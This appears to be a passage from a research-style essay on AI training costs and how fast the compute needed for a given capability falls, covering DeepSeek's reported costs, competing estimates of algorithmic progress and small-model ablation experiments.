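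Developers test ideas on thousands of small models before committing to a big training run, and Lambert thinks the experiments for V3 probably used two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is another $11 million to $22 million. His own team trained about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 before settling on a recipe, and a figure like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. DeepSeek has a large fleet of GPUs and listed 139 technical authors on the V3 report, and he guesses that running the whole company costs closer to $500 million a year.

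He accepts the $5.6 million as a measure of how efficiently V3 learned, and DeepSeek had been clear about what the figure excluded. He objects to treating it as the price of building such a model. Another company with $5.6 million and no experience could not have built one in 2024, though he expected this to be possible within a few years.

The excluded costs matter most for a follower starting from nothing, because it has to pay for the experiments or wait until someone publishes the results.

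### The $294,000 model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had announced the previous September. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six.

The January paper on R1 didn't give a training cost. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because it would reveal that the company had more GPUs than was popularly believed. Epoch AI estimated the compute from details in the paper and put its cost at about $1 million. In September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gave a figure of $294,000, lower than either had suggested.

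DeepSeek again breaks down the cost in GPU-hours, priced at $2 each. It first trained R1-Zero, a version that learned by trial and error, using feedback on whether its answers were correct. This took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Preparing example data took another 5,000 GPU-hours and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. The table doesn't include DeepSeek's earlier tests of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100s.

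The $294,000 figure covers only the step from V3 to R1, although headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* made it look like the price of a complete model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. CTV News compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. That sets the last stage of training one model against the whole training of others.

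The step was cheap partly because this kind of training was new. In early 2025 nobody had spent much on it, so a small amount of compute brought large gains, and V3 was already a strong model to start from. Patel and colleagues expected followers to take longer to catch up once leaders scaled the method. Lambert pointed to a more lasting advantage for followers. Now that they knew o1 was possible, he expected many teams to build something similar for a tenth of the cost. (Whether DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's outputs is a separate dispute, and DeepSeek denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples.)

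### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 cost about what one should have expected. He runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and was defending limits on chip exports to China, but his argument is specific enough to check.

Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to twelve months before Amodei's essay. Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by about the difference that halving the compute would make. By these two estimates, V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

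He didn't give Sonnet's exact cost. If "a few" means two to four, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 7.2 times as much as V3, and even the top of that range is a little below 8. This is why he called DeepSeek "on-trend at best". He summed up V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older and a good deal cheaper, though by nowhere near the ratios people were quoting.

Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that V3 was worse than Sonnet by a factor of two. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend predicts only a three- to fourfold saving, and DeepSeek matched or beat it. Amodei thought a factor of two was generous to DeepSeek, citing Sonnet's better results on real-world coding and on many internal and external tests. The internal tests are not public. V3 beat Sonnet on some mathematics tests, so the right adjustment probably depends on what the model is used for.

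The comparison with Llama makes DeepSeek look better, but Llama is the weaker standard. It was a conventional model without a mixture of experts, and Meta was itself trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of the elevenfold saving may reflect Llama's inefficiency. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models of its own, reached a conclusion close to Amodei's. It compared V3 with models from the leading American companies and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency.

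Patel and colleagues also regarded the falling cost as normal, but they stressed that DeepSeek had reached this combination of cost and capability first. Amodei agreed that this was new for a Chinese company and geopolitically important. The cost trend doesn't determine which companies will keep pace with it, and few people had expected one working under export controls to do so.

Amodei also compared the companies' total resources. Accepting the reported figure of 50,000 Hopper GPUs, he put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the largest American AI companies had only two to three times as many. On that account, DeepSeek was a well-funded company, not a poor one that beat richer rivals through cleverness. Like those rivals, it used a small part of its compute budget for its best-known run.

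Amodei described R1 as essentially a replication of o1. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader thought he had underplayed R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered significantly more important than R1, and wondered whether he had done so on purpose. The objection is partly fair as a point about scientific credit, since DeepSeek published a method that OpenAI had kept to itself, but it doesn't affect his estimate of V3's cost.

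Companies buy far more chips than any one training run needs, and when training gets cheaper they train better models for the same money or more. These two points, both from Amodei's essay, explain most of why investors expected Nvidia to earn trillions of dollars even if a near-frontier model cost only tens of millions to train.

### How far one case goes

V3 shows that in late 2024 a developer with about 2,000 export-compliant GPUs and a lot of prior research could train a model close in capability to those the leaders had released some months earlier. It doesn't show how fast the required compute was falling.

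The lag formula can't give a precise catch-up rate from a single case. Suppose V3 matched models seven to ten months older, and treat dollars as a stand-in for compute. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, which cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much, the implied catch-up rate is anywhere from about 5 to about 30 times a year. If V3 was worse by Amodei's factor of two, the rate is between 2 and 9. V3 is also an unrepresentative case, because it drew attention for being surprisingly cheap. Measuring the rate requires many models, including ordinary ones.

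DeepSeek disclosed less about the training costs of its next major model. The V3 report has a cost table in its introduction. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no such table, and the section on training setup lists data, batch sizes and learning rates but not GPU-hours, dollars or cluster size.

Outsiders can still estimate the compute. The larger version, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. The rule of six gives about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about three times V3's total. At V3's rate of operations per GPU-hour, that is 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier in reasoning by three to six months.

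The dollar figure for V4 is much less certain than V3's because it assumes the same chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Reuters couldn't find out how the official knew.

The estimate also omits post-training, which took a negligible 5,000 GPU-hours for V3 but has since become more elaborate. DeepSeek now trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to imitate all of them. A cost figure for that last run alone would leave out the cost of training the specialists.

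The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Before post-training, it still beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports a research firm's finding that running V4-Flash on benchmark tests cost less than a hundredth as much as running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But low running costs are poor evidence of low training costs. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens when o1 cost $60, and Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

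## Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given score falls

Researchers have estimated the catch-up rate from dozens or hundreds of models, rather than from a single case like DeepSeek-V3, and their estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no prospect of more, the lag formula gives 25 months at the slowest rate and 7 months at the fastest.

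These estimates rely on little data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and most benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two.

### The threefold figure for 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most quoted figure. It draws on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with a known loss (prediction error) on at least one of three standard text collections.

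Newer models usually had more compute as well as better methods, which makes the two hard to separate. Ho and colleagues started from a known formula for how loss falls as a model gets more parameters ($N$) and more training tokens ($D$). They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra tokens, growing by a constant percentage every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{dt})^{\beta}}$$

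Here $t$ is time in years, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of $e^{a+d}$ a year. In their fit, it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise gives a two- to sixfold fall each year, citing a 2024 study.

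Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute. Ho and colleagues found no reduction as large as 10,000-fold in their data, so the long extrapolation may be wrong. They also attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement over the period to more compute and data rather than better methods.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a more basic problem. The formula treats all developers' methods as equally good on any given date, but some are better than others, and a developer's methods probably influence how much data it chooses to train on. Fitting the formula can therefore fail to separate the benefit of better methods from the benefit of more data.

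There is some evidence that the 2024 fit overstates progress because its value of $\beta$, which measures the benefit of more data, is too low. $\beta$ is about 0.04 in the fit, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in the denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Correcting for that would cut the estimate from 2.7-fold a year to roughly 12% a year.

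Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of $\beta$ could differ for other reasons. The fit could instead understate progress, if the companies with the best methods also have the most data. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% or 93%, depending on how the quality of companies' methods was related to the amount of data they had. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for Epoch AI.

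Even a correct version of this estimate would be too low for many followers. It covers only pre-training, so it misses the gains from training a model to follow instructions or to reason. A follower that matches a leader's benchmark scores normally uses those gains too.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, then assumed a straight-line relationship:

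$$C = k \ln F + b$$

If the quality of the methods and data, $b$, rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the training compute $F$ needed for a given capability $C$ falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$, where $k$ is how much capability rises with compute.

Estimating $k$ requires models that share a recipe and differ only in size. The estimate used three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

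Small changes in $k$ affect the estimate a lot because $k$ appears in an exponent. The estimate is 4-fold with $k$ from the LLaMA 2 family and 20-fold with $k$ from LLaMA 3.1. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to about 1 to 50-fold.

The sixfold figure excludes the distilled models that the researchers could identify. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, but an estimate of how fast followers catch up should include these models, because followers can learn from the leader's outputs. Including them gave an estimate of about fivefold. This is a weak test, however, because developers often don't disclose that they have distilled a model.

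In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also used a more direct method. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model to fall in it and the later models that each used less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. Across ten bands, the estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Two bands that overlap by two-thirds, 1.3 to 1.6 and 1.4 to 1.7 on their scale, gave 300-fold and tenfold respectively. The researchers considered this method quite unreliable and had more confidence in the sixfold figure.

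### MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team used the direct method as his main one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He found the case against it unconvincing because the direct method used more models than the sixfold estimate, which gets $k$ from only 12. He also saw no reason to exclude distilled models when measuring how fast others catch up.

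Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models released from March 2023 to September 2025. He used only estimates Epoch AI labels "Confident" or "Likely". For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), he took the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in compute.

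He then tested how much single models matter by removing each model on a line in turn, working out which models now belonged on the line, and refitting it. The table shows the results for the levels he counted.

| Score level | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 to 13 |
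| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold | 8 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 3,300 to 210,000 |

The median is 16-fold. The weighted geometric mean, using weights Scher chose by judgment, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where the data covered less than two months.

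Including the 45 level raises the average from about 25-fold to 57-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with roughly a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week.

He concluded from the removal test that outliers weren't the main reason for the fast rates, and the low ends of the ranges support him. At eight of the nine levels, the fall stays near eightfold a year or higher whichever model he removes. The high ends are less reassuring, because at levels 35 and 40 removing one model raises the rate into the thousands. The same model was the first to reach both levels, and it came out on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Without R1, the trend lines for those levels probably start at Grok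 3.

The data have other weaknesses. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the dataset at each of the four lowest levels, although weaker models trained with less compute had probably reached some of them earlier. Because the method looks for the lowest compute, a single estimate that is too low can determine the line. An early version gave a 200-fold fall because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for two small models.

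#### A check with two Qwen models

Scher tested the result on two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, including 10% added for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. Scher estimated its training compute at $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. It did better on benchmarks with an eleventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell about 47-fold a year.

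The newer model's scores come from its reasoning mode, in which it produced about 60 million tokens on the Index, against 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimated that running the Index cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, so the newer model was about eleven times more expensive to run, though it was eleven times cheaper to train. The reasoning mode doesn't fully explain the newer model's scores, because Scher also compared the two models before post-training and found that they scored very close to each other.

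#### The argument with critics

A commenter on the post thought that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. Their developers were widely thought to make up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so a follower could easily match these models with less. The commenter suggested giving separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

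When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, though a single model still had a noticeable effect on the average. Scher also raised a related problem he couldn't fix, which is that a trend line can start too high if it leaves out early models whose compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but nobody has a good estimate of its compute.

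They also agreed that benchmark tuning and data contamination probably make the method overstate catch-up, since both tend to increase over time and inflate later models' scores.

Scher and the reader disagreed more about inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs. The reader argued that training compute is no longer a good proxy for cost now that models can score higher by thinking longer. Scher replied that running costs are usually small in absolute terms, and cited research in which AI systems developed cyberattacks for about $24 per success. That is a good answer to worries about misuse, since criminals can afford $24, but a weaker one for a company that wants to sell a model, because running costs determine what it can charge.

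#### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Index in September 2025 with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least compute needed to score 65 would be about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a twentieth of DeepSeek's, with an 80% interval from $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. Despite their disagreements, the critical reader's forecast was close to Scher's, at $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a thirteenth of DeepSeek's.

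The date has passed, but the result isn't clear because Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for most models released in 2026. Scher had also expected Artificial Analysis to change the mix of benchmarks in its Index, and a score of 65 on a different mix wouldn't be comparable.

Two models allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks even before post-training. That is only a third less compute than V3.2-Exp used, which is outside Scher's interval, but another model probably reached the same level with less. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026 and has about as many active parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B. If Alibaba trained both on about the same amount of text, Qwen 3.5 Flash took around $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a fifth of V3.2-Exp's total. It scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below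 V3.2's 146.5. A fivefold fall in five months would be fast enough for either forecast to come true, but that figure depends on a guess about the amount of training text and on treating the two scores as equal.

### How the choice of leader changes the rate

The problem with Grok 3 is general, and Grok 4 is an even clearer example. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and gives it 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In January 2026, 202 days later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 86 times less compute. That is a yearly rate of about 3,000-fold ($86^{365/202}$).

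A 3,000-fold rate is implausible. The next table shows the same calculation for Kimi K2.5 with two other starting points, and for another pair of models with nearly identical scores.

| Earlier model | Later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index scores | Days apart | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$, then $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 147.4, then 148.2 | 202 | 3,000-fold |
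| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, then $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 150.0, then 148.2 | 173 | 170-fold |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | Kimi K2.5 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$, then $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.8, then 148.2 | 186 | None (compute rose by a fifth) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$, then $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 142.0, then 142.2 | 93 | 4,000-fold |

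Qwen3-235B came out 16 days after Grok 4 and used about a hundredth of the estimated compute. It scored 1.6 points lower, a difference well within the index's uncertainty. So most of the compute gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 already existed in July 2025, and it reflects how much compute xAI used, or how well Alibaba economized, rather than six months of progress.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "Speculative", those for Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet "Likely", and only the one for R1 "Confident". If Grok 4 took a third of the estimated compute, the 3,000-fold rate would drop to about 430-fold. Grok 4 also used an unusually large amount of compute for post-training, which most estimates for other models leave out, so the figures may not cover the same stages of training.

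Short intervals make these estimates less reliable, because converting them to yearly rates magnifies any error. In an extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with what they estimate was a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are a more ordinary pair, and the leader is known for efficient models. V3 came out six months after Sonnet and used about an eighth of its estimated compute. If the two models are equally good, the compute needed fell at a rate of 64-fold a year. If V3 was worse by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, as Amodei suggested, the saving was fourfold in six months, or 16-fold a year.

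*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for a given capability, while improvements available to everyone saved 7.5-fold over the years studied. The total compute needed for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Comparing a wasteful leader with an efficient follower therefore mixes a gap in skill with a change over time, and only the change over time belongs in a catch-up rate.

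A follower can match a wasteful leader's score with less compute than the leader used. But it can't expect the next leader to be as wasteful, so the commenter's suggestion of two rates is good.

### Three estimates that only seem to agree

Three similar estimates appear to support the threefold figure, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they measure three different things and agree by coincidence. The 2024 study estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Amodei's guess of fourfold a year implies halving every six months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates about threefold a year, or halving every seven and a half months.

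Some improvements help more as models get bigger. The main example is the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, which replaced a design called the LSTM around 2018. Byrnes imagines that developers adopted the Transformer in 2018, changed nothing else, and trained bigger models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the 2024 method would count that growth as tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, even though nobody had improved an algorithm in those years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports his argument with experiments on small models, and Anson Ho largely accepts it.

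One commenter doubted that the 2024 method makes this mistake, since the data include models of different sizes from different years. If newer models were no better at the same compute, the fit should show no progress. But the commenter added that time and compute are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy, which weakens this defence.

Amodei's fourfold figure puzzled Byrnes because a fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold, far more than he thinks better algorithms saved in that time. (Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and thought it had been lower earlier.) Byrnes suspects that some gains are counted twice. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of peak speed, then at 40% after it buys more, because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get the speed back to 60%, the company may count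 this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the same 60%. Multiplying the company's growth in compute by its algorithmic gains would then count the same improvement twice.

Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer, one correction to how developers balanced model size against training text, and further gains from better data. He says he has no experience training language models, and one commenter listed 15 newer techniques that his main source didn't test. He raised his estimate after this and other comments.

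#### The price of running a model

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a model, so their results can't be used directly in a calculation about training compute. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. An earlier study found that token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

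The price of a given score, accounting for the tokens used, fell fivefold to tenfold a year among models that offered the best value. The tests covered science questions, mathematics and software engineering, although the software data came from only 19 models. On GPQA, the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

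Part of the fall in price came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running them. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks this figure is right and attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on them reach scores that once required a large model.

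Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. So although a follower can offer last year's performance cheaply, the rising cost of offering this year's could limit how widely it can serve its model, even after it has matched a leader's score.

### Which rate applies to a follower

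The right figure depends on the question. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips. The answer depends on how many copies of a model the existing chips can run, so he relies mainly on running costs. He pools four estimates and gets a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. He notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, and that learning the true rate would do more to settle his question than learning all his other inputs together.

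A follower trying to match a test score can use better data, reasoning training and existing models, so rates that include those gains are more relevant to it. After reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Both are judgments, not measurements, and rely heavily on the same Epoch AI compute data. Since Scher's method probably overstates the rate, tenfold seems the better guess for a follower chasing an efficient leader. At that rate, a follower with a fixed budget of a tenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind.

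The cost of reaching any single score probably does not keep falling tenfold a year for long. Nanochat matched GPT-2 seven years later at a 600th of the cost, a drop of about 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. At tenfold a year, the cost would have fallen ten-million-fold. Karpathy could perhaps have spent less, but not 16,000 times less, since his run cost only $73.

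## Experiments on which improvements work with little compute

The lag formula assumes that a better method helps a follower's small training run as much as the leader's large one. Estimates based on released models can't test this, because every model combines many methods. Several groups have instead trained small models with and without particular methods and compared the results.

They report a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss:

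$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old method takes $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and the new one takes $10^{20}$, the gain is 3. A *scale-independent* improvement has the same gain in small and large runs. The gain from a *scale-dependent* improvement grows with compute, so a follower using the same method as the leader can gain much less from it.

### Tests on a small GPT-2

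In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used published results to sort seven well-known advances into these two groups, which they call compute-independent and compute-dependent. They then tested five of the seven on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account by one of the researchers, reports that the first version of the study used a single model with about 165 million parameters. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. A later version of the study used two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with size.

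Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The researchers counted how many steps a modified model needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. If it never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the modified model's best loss.

| Method | What it does | Group | Gain in published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates each token to all earlier ones at once | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
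| Mixture of experts | Uses only some parameters for each token | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Looks back at only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less information about earlier tokens | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes how far apart tokens are | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
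| Layer normalization | Rescales numbers inside the network to steady training | Independent | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data on the chip, with the same arithmetic | Independent | 1 (but runs 2 to 4 times faster) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. A developer with very little compute could still cut the compute it needs for training to about a third with the last three methods, while sparse attention would have nearly doubled it.

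The experiments only loosely support the sorting. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, although a scale-independent gain should stay constant. The reported gains for sparse and multi-query attention at the larger size also conflict with the losses in the same table. Both models ended with a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.418 and 3.535, against 3.542), which means a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly helpful as the model grew, which would strengthen the case that it is scale-dependent. The runs were also shorter than the roughly 600,000 steps a model of this kind needs to finish learning.

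The estimates of large gains come from the literature. For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it, in which the best rival systems used about 23 and 52 times as much compute and did no better. Their upper figure for mixture of experts is the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which they acknowledge also reflects other differences between the models.

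### Why most gains stay small and two keep growing

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a group at MIT set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The group took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and retuned the learning rate each time. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step earlier in each layer. Simplifying that step gave 1.09. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) gave 1.67, rotary position embedding 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05.

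These gains don't multiply. If they did, undoing four of the changes at once would have required 3.55 times as much compute, but it required only 1.33 times as much. The researchers suspect that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so replacing a single part with its older version does more damage than going back to the old design.

Together, the tested changes, including replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at about $10^{15}$ FLOP. The group then multiplied this by published estimates for three improvements it couldn't test well at this size: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenization. The result was about 76, far below 22,000.

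To see whether scale explained the rest, the group trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to each design:

$$L - L_{\min} = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$L_{\min}$ is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent $\alpha$, which sets how fast the remaining loss falls as compute $C$ rises, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the changes between them save about the same factor of compute at any scale. The LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Setting its curve equal to the modern Transformer's shows that the modern Transformer's gain over it grows roughly as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

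The other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale is how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger model. With 100 times the compute, their rule calls for about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022, a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens works better. By the MIT group's formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule gains a factor of only 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and about 18 at $10^{24}$.

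At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which the group takes as the 2023 compute level, the Transformer contributes a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

This total is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The group has already revised the total from 6,930, the figure in its abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference.

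### 21,400-fold or 155-fold

An earlier version of the paper extended the projection to 2025. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports the result in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). If compute grows as it actually did, projected efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it rises 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which a developer can make only once.

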